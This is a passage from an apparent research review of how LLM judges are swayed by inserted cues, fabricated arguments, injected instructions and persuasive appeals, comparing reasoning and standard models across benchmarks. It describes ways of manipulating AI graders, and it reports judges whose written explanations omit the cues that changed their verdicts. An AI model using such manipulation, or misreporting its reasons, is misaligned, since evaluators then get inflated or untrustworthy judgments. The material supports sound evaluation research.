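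A pilot test on 100 history questions also suggests that "let me think" doesn't consistently draw judges toward the option that follows it. With the phrase between the options and the wrong one second, accuracy rose from 77% to 81% for R1 and from 82% to 85% for V3, but fell from 77% to 67% for OpenAI's o1-mini and from 53% to 48% for the smallest DeepSeek reasoning model. That last model was barely above chance without the phrase, so its low robustness rate of 0.62 is weak evidence of the phrase's effect.

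### Fabricated arguments

Longer insertions give a cleaner test because their position varies. Shallow reasoning reduced robustness the most. On preference pairs, the reasoning models' robustness rate was 0.40 under shallow reasoning and 0.60 under fake reflection. A rate of 0.40 is lower than coin tosses would give, so chance does not easily explain it.

Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist fabricated arguments better on facts, while standard models resist them better on preferences. They publish detailed accuracies for one set of each type, Truthy-DPO and chemistry, with these averages after the insertion:

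| Insertion | Truthy-DPO, standard | Truthy-DPO, reasoning | Chemistry, standard | Chemistry, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow reasoning | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Deep reasoning | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Fake reflection | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

Reasoning models have a large advantage on chemistry, and better knowledge of chemistry does not seem to explain it. In the short-cue experiment, the two groups started with almost the same accuracy on the chemistry questions, 78% for standard models and 76% for reasoning models. The right option came first in that experiment, so these figures only approximate the starting points here. One standard model, GPT-4o, still scored 55%, 73% and 74% under the three insertions, which equals or beats the reasoning average each time.

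On Truthy-DPO, reasoning models trail standard models by at most 5 points, and the gap is widest for "shallow reasoning", the insertion that least resembles reasoning. The researchers produced it by asking Claude 3.5 for a vague appeal to authority, popularity or general correctness. The resulting sentences, such as "Many experts believe A is better", contain no steps to follow and are close to the majority and authority cues of the April study. Deep reasoning better tests whether an argument's form can mislead a judge, and on that test the two groups do equally well on preferences.

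The researchers attribute the split to rigid reasoning, which they say prevents factual errors but leaves a model open to persuasive narratives. The April results suggested a simpler explanation, that reasoning helps where a judge can work out the answer itself. If so, reasoning models should do better on facts and about the same on preferences, which is roughly what the table shows.

### Models that share a base

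The researchers compare models of similar size, but matching size alone does not isolate the effect of reasoning. R1-70b is based on Llama, so it differs from Qwen2.5-72B in more than reasoning. The 7B reasoning model comes from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, not the general one in the test. Closer pairs are R1 with V3, and DeepSeek's 14B and 32B reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, from which DeepSeek trained them. The next table gives each pair's average accuracy after the three short cues and after the three fabricated arguments, with the standard model first.

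| Pair | Truthy-DPO, short cues | Truthy-DPO, arguments | Chemistry, short cues | Chemistry, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 / R1 | 34% / 67% | 51% / 55% | 62% / 79% | 33% / 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B / R1-14B | 43% / 60% | 55% / 45% | 45% / 77% | 34% / 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / R1-32B | 47% / 65% | 53% / 52% | 53% / 83% | 33% / 64% |

After short cues, the reasoning model in every pair was more accurate than the standard model on both preferences and facts. After fabricated arguments, the reasoning model was far more accurate on chemistry, but the preference results were mixed. By contrast, after fabricated arguments, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 led the standard gpt-5-chat-latest by 10 points on preferences and trailed it by 3 on chemistry. These two models belong to the same series, but OpenAI has not said whether they share a base model.

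These accuracies were measured with the cue inserted, so they also depend on how accurate each model was without it. They depend on position bias too, because the right answer came first in the short-cue tests. o1-mini scored 97 to 99% on Truthy-DPO under short cues, far above every other model, most likely because it chose the first answer almost every time. V3 tends to choose the second answer. In the April study's position test, with the better answer first and no inserted phrase, V3 was right on 59% of Truthy-DPO pairs and R1 on 73%. If the two experiments are comparable, short cues lowered V3's accuracy by about 25 points and R1's by about 6.

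Some evidence conflicts with this. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that R1-32B scores nearly 0.15 lower than Qwen2.5-32B in robustness, and those two models do share a base. Without a consistency rate, this gap could again be noise. Their tables are also inconsistent. After the wait cue on Truthy-DPO, one table gives an average accuracy of 57% for both groups, while the model-by-model figures average 52% for standard models and 67% for reasoning models. The pairs are therefore a rough check, but they give little support to the claim that reasoning makes a judge easier to fool on matters of preference.

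### What the reasoning traces contain

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, show their chains of thought. Wang, Tang and colleagues compared some of these traces with and without a cue, marking expressions of doubt and confidence. They concluded that short cues suppress doubt and inflate confidence, and that models absorb fabricated arguments into their thinking.

The evidence that the wait cue removes doubt consists of single examples. In one, R1 considers whether the deep web (the part of the internet that search engines don't index) is mostly illegal. It answers correctly both with and without the cue. The researchers mark two expressions of doubt without the cue and none with it, but one of the two is a plain statement that calling the deep web mostly illegal would be inaccurate.

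In another example, QwQ-32B answers a question about what proteins do. Its expressions of doubt fall from four to one when the cue "Let me think" is added, and the researchers say the cue simplifies the model's reasoning. But the trace with the cue is longer, at 280 words against 223, and the answer is again right both times. The order of the two options also differs between the traces, so the cue is not the only thing that changed.

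The verdict seems to change in only one of the short-cue examples, the April study's question about a nearby restaurant. R1 leans towards answer B without the cue. With the cue "However, on the second thought", it chooses answer A, which comes before the phrase, so the example is an odd illustration of a bias towards the later answer.

Even two traces from the same prompt would differ at a temperature of 0.7. To show that a cue reduces doubt, researchers would have to count expressions of doubt over many questions, compare the change with the variation between repeated runs, and check whether the verdicts that changed were the ones in which doubt had disappeared.

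Evidence that models copy fabricated arguments is a little stronger, since the same wording appears in the prompt and in the trace. On a question about the energy of phenol, QwQ-32B repeats a flawed step from the inserted text and writes that it seems consistent. The researchers infer that models cannot tell outside text from their own reasoning. R1's trace on the restaurant question suggests otherwise. R1 writes that many experts prefer answer A but that it still needs to reason for itself, and later guesses that the experts like A because it offers a solution. Since R1 attributes the opinion to other people throughout, the trace looks more like deference to experts than confusion about whose opinion it is.

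### Whether a written reason reveals the cause

All of this assumes that a judge's written explanation reflects what influenced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Other studies have tested whether judges also fail to mention such influences, but they used standard models that write only a short justification.

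In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. The pairs were either explanations of factual topics or pieces of creative writing. On the factual pairs, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, and none of its justifications mentioned the dates. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found no mention of the labels in its judges' justifications.

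On factual pairs, Google's Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications, and the swap moved its choices by 37 points. On creative writing, it never mentioned the date, yet the swap still moved its choices by 31 points. For Qwen3-235B, mentions fell from 57% on factual pairs to 5% on creative writing, while the shift went from 32 to 29 points. Perhaps these judges mention a date only where it sounds like a good reason, as it does for factual questions, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. If so, their written reasons are least informative on questions of taste, which also lack an independent check.

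Tapwal and colleagues asked whether an explanation changes when the verdict does not. They had five small standard models (7 to 9 billion parameters) compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries in each pair. Two people checked 100 pairs; one judged 94 of them to be ties and the other 92. The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the output of an older extraction program, reversed these labels, or replaced them with meaningless badges.

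Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed, though it is uncertain by how much. The researchers measure the change as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between numerical representations of the two texts, so 0 means no difference. They report averages of 0.75 to 0.81. These would imply a cosine of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. In their test of padded summaries, the ordinary prompt gave a more believable 0.14 to 0.18, so the larger figures may measure something else. The share of these explanations that echoed the labels ranged from about 43% for Mistral-7B to 10% or less for three of the other judges.

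The study is less clear about what caused the verdicts. Without labels, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 pairs. It chose summary 1 every time when that summary was labelled as the language model's work, and also every time after the researchers reversed the labels. The other four judges chose summary 1 in 75 to 100% of cases under reversed labels. The presence of labels seems to have pushed these judges towards summary 1, whichever summary had the "language model" label. If so, neither an explanation praising the "language model" summary nor the researchers' own account, that the judge followed its label, would reliably identify the cause.

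Researchers can test what causes a model's judgments by changing its internal state, without relying on its explanations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran judges on answers with and without a cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful. They recorded the activations in each layer and estimated the direction v in which the cue moved them. During a new judgment, they replaced the activations h in one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding the direction when the input had no cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

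Xu and colleagues claim that this direction is enough to control the score, but not that cues normally act through it. Their default prompt did not ask for a chain of thought. Applying the same intervention to a reasoning model before and after it writes its trace could test whether reasoning weakens a cue's influence or the trace just doesn't mention that influence.

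## Matched reasoning and standard models on judge benchmarks

A judge benchmark is a fixed set of judging tasks with known correct verdicts, and a judge's score is usually the share it gets right. On some benchmarks, the wrong answer is tempting without any added cue in the prompt because it is longer, more polished or more detailed than the right one. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four matched pairs of reasoning and standard models on five benchmarks. The reasoning models were usually more accurate, but all four did worse than their standard counterparts on BiasBench, a small benchmark with attractive wrong answers.

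### What the five benchmarks contain

RewardBench collects answer pairs from earlier datasets, and a judge that guesses at random scores 50%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, count 2,985 pairs: 1,431 on maths and code, 814 from conversation and 740 on safety, where the judge has to recognise whether the assistant should have refused. The conversation pairs fall into two categories, Chat (358 pairs) and the more difficult Chat Hard (456).

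Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, keeping the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, style should not reveal which is right. The set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on code. Zhang and colleagues used a larger version with 620 pairs, half of them on knowledge. Under the original rules, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores zero, and one that picks at random each time scores about 25%.

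*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. A hundred pairs come from existing preference data, and the other 319 are adversarial. For many of the adversarial pairs, the researchers took a second instruction that resembled the first and used an answer to it as the wrong answer. For the train-ticket question, the wrong answer might be a well-organized explanation of what one adult and two children pay. In one subset, a stronger model writes the wrong answer, so it tends to look better than the right one. Judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs.

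BiasBench, called EvalBiasBench in *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), has only 80 items. To build it, Park, Jwa and colleagues ran several standard models on LLMBar and similar sets and looked for patterns in the wrong answers that fooled the models. They kept the patterns that misled most of the models in further tests, then selected, edited or wrote examples of each.

| Type | Items | What the wrong answer does |
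|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | runs on longer than the right one |
| Concreteness | 14 | cites sources, figures or technical terms |
| Empty reference | 13 | summarises a text the user forgot to supply |
| Content continuation | 12 | continues the user's text instead of doing the task |
| Nested instruction | 12 | answers a question contained in the user's text |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | repeats something well known instead of what the user asked for |

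All the researchers had to agree that a reader could objectively tell the right answer from the wrong one. Except in the items that test length bias, the longer answer was less than twice as long as the shorter one. A high score means the judge noticed the error despite the wrong answer's appeal.

The fifth benchmark concerns instructions that someone has planted in an answer to influence the judge. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge from eight tasks: translating and summarising text, translating, summarising and writing code, logic, maths, and recall of professional knowledge. Each item has a reference answer and a deliberately poor one. The judge scores the poor answer from 1 to 10, with and without the added text, and the researchers calculate

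iSDR = (1/N) Σ [0.1(s′ᵢ − sᵢ) − (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)]

sᵢ and s′ᵢ are the judge's scores before and after the change, and qᵢ and q′ᵢ are automatic estimates of the answer's quality, from 0 to 1. The abbreviation stands for improved score difference rate, and a high score on this benchmark is bad. If the judge's score rises from 3 to 6 while the quality stays the same, the item contributes 0.3.

### Results for the four pairs

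Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which also appeared in the 2025 cue experiments, and three pairs from the Qwen series. The table gives the standard model's score first. The RobustJudge column shows the average iSDR, where lower is better, and the other columns show percentages.

| Pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench | RobustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 89.74 → 91.18 | 84.19 → 80.48 | 76.49 → 79.00 | 81.25 → 65.00 | −0.098 → −0.180 |
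| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 89.31 → 91.05 | 60.40 → 79.75 | 67.71 → 79.31 | 82.50 → 67.50 | −0.138 → −0.094 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct / Thinking | 89.88 → 92.01 | 74.00 → 83.87 | 59.25 → 83.07 | 81.25 → 77.50 | 0.046 → −0.237 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct / Thinking | 88.96 → 92.90 | 79.45 → 82.42 | 64.55 → 77.55 | 80.00 → 75.00 | 0.026 → −0.190 |

Reasoning helped in all four model pairs on RewardBench and LLMBar and in three of the four on JudgeBench, where QwQ-32B gained 19 points. Huang and colleagues report larger gains in maths and code than elsewhere. R1 was the exception on JudgeBench, and Huang and colleagues attribute its poor results on the knowledge questions to a training method that makes it more likely to invent facts. If the test used the version with 620 response pairs, as several of the scores suggest, a deficit of seven or eight points on the knowledge questions would account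 for all of R1's loss. The pattern was similar in Wang and colleagues' exam results, where R1 was far steadier than V3 in maths and chemistry but hardly steadier in history.

The gains on RewardBench and LLMBar are not independent evidence, because RewardBench includes LLMBar, which makes up most of its Chat Hard category. Six of the eight LLMBar scores match a whole number of correct judgments out of 319, the number of adversarial pairs, so Huang and colleagues seem to have used only those pairs. If so, the Qwen3-30B reasoning model judged 76 more pairs correctly than its standard counterpart. That would add 2.5 points to a score on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, more than the 2.1 points the model gained. R1 judged only 8 more LLMBar pairs correctly than V3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

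### Why LLMBar and BiasBench point in opposite directions

A judge can get better at noticing that an answer ignores the instruction and still give too much credit for length or detail. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning models often rate each answer against a list of criteria, so an answer full of figures and references gets credit for depth even if it is wrong. On LLMBar, by contrast, they say the wrong answer visibly does a different task, and the reasoning models repeatedly check what the prompt requires.

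This could happen with the ticket question. Suppose one answer gives 30 euros and the other wrongly gives 36, citing section 4.2 of the fare rules and a surcharge for shared journeys. A judge that rates accuracy, depth and level of detail separately might prefer the second answer on two of the three criteria. The extra detail would not affect a judge that checks only whether the total is right.

But the two benchmarks overlap more than this explanation implies. Park and colleagues took some of their patterns from failures on LLMBar, and two of their six types, content continuation and nested instruction, consist of answers that do the wrong task. LLMBar's wrong answers also often look better than the right ones. If the explanation is correct, reasoning models should do worse than standard models on the length and concreteness items and at least match them on the items about instructions.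 Huang and colleagues name length and concreteness as the qualities that earn excessive scores, but those two types contain only 31 items in total.

The later standard models in these pairs scored 80% or more. This is all the more surprising because Park and colleagues looked for wrong answers that had fooled standard models of 2023 and 2024, which might have made the set hardest for standard models.

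Every item in BiasBench has a right answer that the researchers considered objectively recognisable. The lower scores are therefore evidence that an attractive style can mislead a reasoning judge even when there is a definite error to find, which complicates the claim that reasoning protects a judge wherever the correct verdict can be checked. The scores cannot show that reasoning fails on subjective tasks.

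### How much 80 items can show

Each BiasBench item is worth 1.25 points, and all eight scores are multiples of that. The reasoning models therefore lost 13 items in the DeepSeek pair, 12 in the QwQ pair, 3 in the Qwen3-30B pair and 4 in the Qwen3-Next pair.

The two losses are too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose the Qwen3-30B reasoning model failed three items that its counterpart got right, and the two models had the same result on every other item. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. With four items, this would happen an eighth of the time. If the models also differed on other items, in both directions, the evidence would be even weaker.

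The large losses are harder to attribute to chance. R1 was wrong on 28 items and V3 on 15. If R1 missed all 15 items that V3 missed, plus 13 more, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 4,000. At the other extreme, if the two models had no errors in common, it would be about 7%. Models from the same base probably share many errors, so the true figure should be well below 7%.

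All four comparisons use the same 80 items, so anything unusual about the items could affect every pair, which limits how much the comparisons confirm one another. A judge can also fail on one type of item and pass the rest. In Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got 50% on empty references and at least 91% on every other type. Park and colleagues warn that the set lacks variety, that some of its wrong answers are unlike anything a real model would write, and that researchers should use it only to support other benchmarks. A cautious reading is that R1 and QwQ-32B were more susceptible than their counterparts to the attractive errors in this set, and that the newer Qwen3 models may not be.

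Huang and colleagues also propose a remedy, PlanJudge, in which the judge follows a written evaluation plan.

### Injected instructions

The published averages on RobustJudge improved in three pairs and worsened in one, from −0.138 for Qwen2.5-32B to −0.094 for QwQ-32B. This change is less than half a point on the ten-point scale, but Huang and colleagues' general claim that reasoning makes judges more robust to injected instructions holds for only three of their four pairs.

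A larger problem is that the averages seem to reflect, at least in part, how harshly a judge marks a poor answer even without added text. Each average covers nine conditions, including one in which no text is added. Under the formula of Li and colleagues, that condition should score zero because nothing has changed. In the comparison, its values instead range from −0.434 for R1 to −0.109 for the standard Qwen3-Next model, and the reasoning model scores lower in every pair.

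Subtracting each model's score in the unaltered condition from its average in the other eight gives a fairer comparison. In three pairs, the reasoning model's score rises more: 0.29 for R1 and 0.18 for V3, 0.25 for QwQ-32B and 0.08 for its standard counterpart, and 0.22 for the Qwen3-Next reasoning model and 0.15 for its standard counterpart. The scores of the two Qwen3-30B models both rise by 0.20. If this reading of the table is right, the reasoning models grade more strictly but are no more resistant to manipulation.

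That would agree with the tests by Li and colleagues, in which the reasoning judges, R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had no consistent advantage over the others. But the study did not match them with standard versions, and robustness also varied with the prompt template. Judges were more vulnerable on summaries and open-ended generation than on logic, maths and recall. The researchers suggest that judges find it harder to separate manipulation from quality in a summary because its fluency, relevance and completeness are partly subjective. However, the more vulnerable tasks also include writing Python functions, which can be checked objectively by running tests.

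### Switching reasoning on and off

The Qwen pairs above are separately trained models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* instead compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of hybrid models, using small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On RewardBench, thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at each size.

In the bias tests, which used the 4B model, thinking raised the robustness rate (which the researchers call consistency) by about 6 points on average across six cues. The benefit depended heavily on the category. The last two columns below are means over five of the cues: swapped answers, an alleged majority, the name of the system behind an answer, an assistant's social identity and an irrelevant remark.

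| Category | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Robustness, off | Robustness, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 96.1% |

The Reasoning category consists of maths and code, where one answer is demonstrably wrong. With thinking on, the model made far fewer mistakes there and kept far more of its verdicts.

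Chat contains general requests to an assistant and is the most subjective of the four categories. Thinking barely changed robustness there. When a sentence named the system behind an answer, the rate fell slightly with thinking, from 97.7% to 96.9%, and it also fell in Chat Hard, from 85.7% to 83.7%. If the sample of 1,000 pairs followed RewardBench's proportions, it held about 120 Chat pairs, so the 0.8-point fall in Chat is about one verdict. Both rates were also near 95%, which left little room to improve. The smaller models had more room, and thinking raised their accuracy on Chat from 64% to 83% and from 86% to 93%, so reasoning can help a weak judge with ordinary conversation. However, the researchers measured robustness only for the 4B model, so it is unknown whether thinking would also have helped the smaller ones resist cues.

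Chat Hard consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, so it mainly tests whether an answer did what the user asked. Its 19-point gain in accuracy therefore fits the LLMBar results for the larger Qwen models. It also fits the length test, in which another model padded the losing answer. The 4B model kept 71.9% of its Chat Hard verdicts after the padding with thinking on, compared with 59.5% with thinking off. That improvement does not fit well with the BiasBench results, though padding a losing answer is a milder test than writing a wrong answer to be attractive.

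In the Safety category, the right verdict depends on a policy about what an assistant should refuse. Thinking added 3.5 points for the 4B model and less than half a point for the other two. A rubric describing a proper refusal raised the 4B model's accuracy to 95.3% without thinking. Extended reasoning can't work out a policy that the prompt leaves out. Safety verdicts don't fit neatly into either the factual or the preference group.

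As in the earlier cue experiments, the robustness figures include verdicts that changed by chance. The researchers also used Qwen's recommended temperatures, 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with it on, so some of the 13-point gain on maths and code may come from less erratic verdicts.

### Tasks on which reasoning adds little

Zhang and colleagues also switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, which adds tests of factual accuracy, following detailed instructions and staying on topic. Even with thinking off, the models wrote a short explanation before their verdict. Reasoning helped most in maths and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy there.

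Knowledge questions have checkable answers, so this division is not one between facts and preferences. In one published case, the question was how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The standard judge preferred the more detailed answer, which gave the wrong count. The reasoning judge did the calculation, ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8, and chose correctly. In another case, two answers disagreed about a multiple-choice question on testing a patient's sense of vibration. The correct option was D, but the reasoning judge decided it was I and rejected the right answer.

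Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning can hurt when the judge widens its evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. The vibration case looks more like an ordinary factual error, which reasoning would not correct if the model lacked the fact. The standard judge got the verdict right, but partly because it favoured the more detailed answer, the same preference that led to its error in the maths case. This single verdict doesn't show that the standard judge was better at knowledge questions.

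If reasoning is useful on only some pairs, a program could learn which ones need it. The researchers trained one, called RACER, on records of when each mode had been right and how many tokens (pieces of text) it had used. With a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its reasoning counterpart, the standard judge alone was 67.3% accurate, and the reasoning judge alone was 79.9% accurate but used about four times as many tokens. RACER reached 80.9% with about three times as many tokens as the standard judge. Choosing pairs at random for reasoning gave 76.1% and used slightly more tokens than RACER, so RACER had found pairs on which reasoning was worth the extra tokens. When the researchers let a Qwen3 model switch reasoning on or off itself, it used reasoning almost every time.

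These experiments measured accuracy without adding cues, so they provide only indirect evidence about bias. Larger standard judges also had less room for improvement, and the largest Qwen3 judge tested had 8 billion parameters, so the benefit of reasoning may be smaller for today's much larger judges.

### A test based on people's ratings

The closest test to a preference test in Huang and colleagues' comparison uses HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers selected pairs in which answer A had the better overall score but answer B was better on one of the five qualities. They asked each judge for an overall verdict and then for a verdict on that quality alone. The reversal rate is the share of pairs where the judge switched to B, out of those where it first chose A. Switching is desirable here because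 the question has changed.

| Pair | Overall accuracy | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 78.2% → 73.6% | 87.8% → 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 71.1% → 76.5% | 83.2% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct / Thinking | 72.8% → 78.1% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct / Thinking | 75.9% → 77.9% | 82.5% → 91.2% |

The reasoning model had the higher reversal rate in every pair, so the reasoning models were better at applying the criterion in the prompt. This agrees with the LLMBar results and suggests that reasoning helps judges follow instructions even when the criterion depends on human ratings.

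Overall accuracy, which is closer to a measure of preference, rose by 2 to 5 points in the three Qwen pairs and fell by nearly 5 in the DeepSeek pair. But the overall labels are questionable. In the published example, the user wants a Facebook ad headline for a $500,000 home in Seattle. The answer labelled as better is rated 0 for both helpfulness and correctness. It wins by 10 to 8 because the overall score is apparently the sum of all five ratings, and it has 4 points for verbosity while the other answer has none. Someone choosing a headline might well prefer the other answer, which is rated higher for helpfulness and correctness. With labels like these, a judge can lose accuracy by agreeing with what most users would want, so neither the Qwen gains nor R1's loss is good evidence about how reasoning affects judgments of preference.

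## Persuasive rewording of the answers being judged

The wrong answers in BiasBench differ from the right ones in content as well as style. A more direct test of style rewords an answer without changing its content and has the judge score it again. When researchers did this with wrong solutions to maths problems, many standard models scored the solutions slightly higher if they contained a persuasive sentence. In a study of contested legal cases, better advocates won more often before every model judge, and extra reasoning had no consistent effect.

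### Rhetoric, tone and substance

Suppose an answer to the train-ticket question wrongly gives 36 euros. Its writer could add a rhetorical appeal, such as praise for the judge or a claim of expert approval, or state the total in a more certain tone. Neither change corrects the total, so a robust judge should keep its verdict. But if the writer adds that children pay full fare on this route, the substance of the answer changes. That claim may be false, but the judge should consider it, so a changed verdict is not in itself a sign of bias.

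Several studies change only the tone of the answers. Tapwal and colleagues found that more confident wording could shift both the verdicts and the explanations of their small standard judges, even when the summaries were otherwise identical. CALM rewrites answers to sound emotional, and an October 2026 study of self-debiasing uses assertive phrasing as well as invented authority.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, varied both the reasoning and the tone of challenges. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and challenged one model with the other's answer. Formal challenges contained the other model's full reasoning, part of it, or only its answer. Casual ones were short remarks like those a user might type. The eight models, all standard, accepted a challenge more often when it included detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong.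 They also accepted casual remarks more often than formal critiques, even when the remarks gave little or no justification. Tone may not fully explain this second result, because in the published examples only the formal challenges include an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis.

The same models were less likely to choose the rival answer when they compared both answers side by side than when a user presented it in a follow-up message. Tests in conversation may therefore overstate how easily a judge can be persuaded.

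A long argument can also persuade without its reasons doing the work. In Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, one model tries to talk another out of a correct exam answer. A small reasoning model, Hunyuan-7B, persuaded the standard model Qwen2.5-7B in 46.3% of cases when it sent only its final message, and in 65.8% when it included its chain of thought. The researchers then replaced the chain of thought with other text:

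| Text sent with the final message | Persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The model's own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random words and fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the gain from the chain of thought therefore came from something other than its logic. Content still mattered, because the final message was less persuasive with another model's reasoning, which may have contradicted it, than with no reasoning.

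### Appeals added to wrong maths solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether rhetorical appeals affect the grading of maths solutions, where they should make no difference. They took up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a wrong solution to each question, with mistakes in calculation, logic or notation, and the researchers checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. Fourteen judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal. None was a reasoning model, and the researchers prompted them to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning steps.

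The next table covers the four judges in the main results: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each appeal has 24 cases, one for each judge on each of the six benchmarks. The average changes are calculated from the published scores.

| Appeal | What it invokes | Cases with a higher score | Average change | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the judge's supposed earlier verdicts | 22 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
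| Reciprocity | the author's effort, which deserves a return | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | the judge's role as a logical model | 20 | +1.8% | 0.0% |
| Authority | approval by an expert | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | the judge's intelligence | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | widespread agreement | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | the author's difficulties | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues report average score increases ranging from 0.89% for appeals to pity to 3.55% for appeals to consistency, but these averages include only the cases in which the score rose. When all 24 cases are included, appeals to pity and to an alleged majority lowered scores on average. The appeals to pity include an admission that the solution may have shortcomings, so a judge could reasonably mark it down.

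The researchers call GPT-4o the most robust judge. Its largest score increase was 4.2%, from 3.16 to 3.30 points, when a reciprocity appeal accompanied solutions to MMLU questions. Across all seven appeals and six benchmarks, it gave higher scores in only 14 of 42 cases, and its average change was slightly negative. Claims that a majority favoured the answer lowered the scores it gave on every benchmark. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4, which never sided with the alleged majority in CoBBLEr, was avoiding the favoured answer rather than ignoring the claim. GPT-4o mini gave higher scores in at most 12 of 42 cases, so it was more robust by that measure.

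Other judges' scores changed more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest increase was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. The smallest Llama model raised its score by 53% when an expert had supposedly approved the solutions to competition problems, but by only 3 to 5% on the other five benchmarks. The competition set has just 40 questions, so the 53% increase is best treated as an outlier.

The judges already scored wrong solutions generously, and these increases are small by comparison. GPT-4o gave wrong solutions between 2.6 and 3.3 points out of 5 on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them between 3.9 and 4.4. Some of this generosity may be legitimate, because the prompt asks for one score covering clarity and completeness as well as correctness. But the combined score makes the task less objective than it looks, and some of the appeals also assert that the solution is clear. A comparison with a neutral sentence of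 similar length would have shown how much of each change came from the appeal and how much from adding any text.

Appeals were more effective in combination. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, appeals to consistency and identity together raised scores by an average of 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. The same judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems. When the researchers added a consistency appeal to solution A, its share of wins rose from 36% to 42%, with nearly all the gain coming from comparisons that had been ties. B's share hardly changed.

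### Larger judges, warnings and written steps

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not substantially more resistant, but in their results this depends on the appeal. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the average score increase under a claim of expert approval falls with size, from 8.6% for the smallest model to 5.4%, 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.9% for the largest, 72-billion-parameter model. The consistency appeal has no such trend. It raised scores by 2.4% for the 14-billion-parameter judge and 4.0% for the largest.

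The researchers also note that an appeal succeeded more often with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion version. However, they count only higher scores as successes, and the smaller model often lowered its score, in one case by 13%. Its average change in either direction was 2.8%, compared with 1.2% for the larger model. A judge that marks down a solution because of an irrelevant sentence isn't robust, although no one could exploit that to get a better mark.

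Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals, including consistency, but not of identity or reciprocity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect, because the judge worked the persuasive language into its justification. Both results come from one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on one benchmark, where no single appeal had raised scores by more than 1.8% before either instruction was added. With so little inflation to remove, the test is weak evidence about how well warnings work in general. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that asking a standard model to think step by step made it slightly harder to persuade, on both exam questions and matters of opinion.

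### When a judge should be open to persuasion

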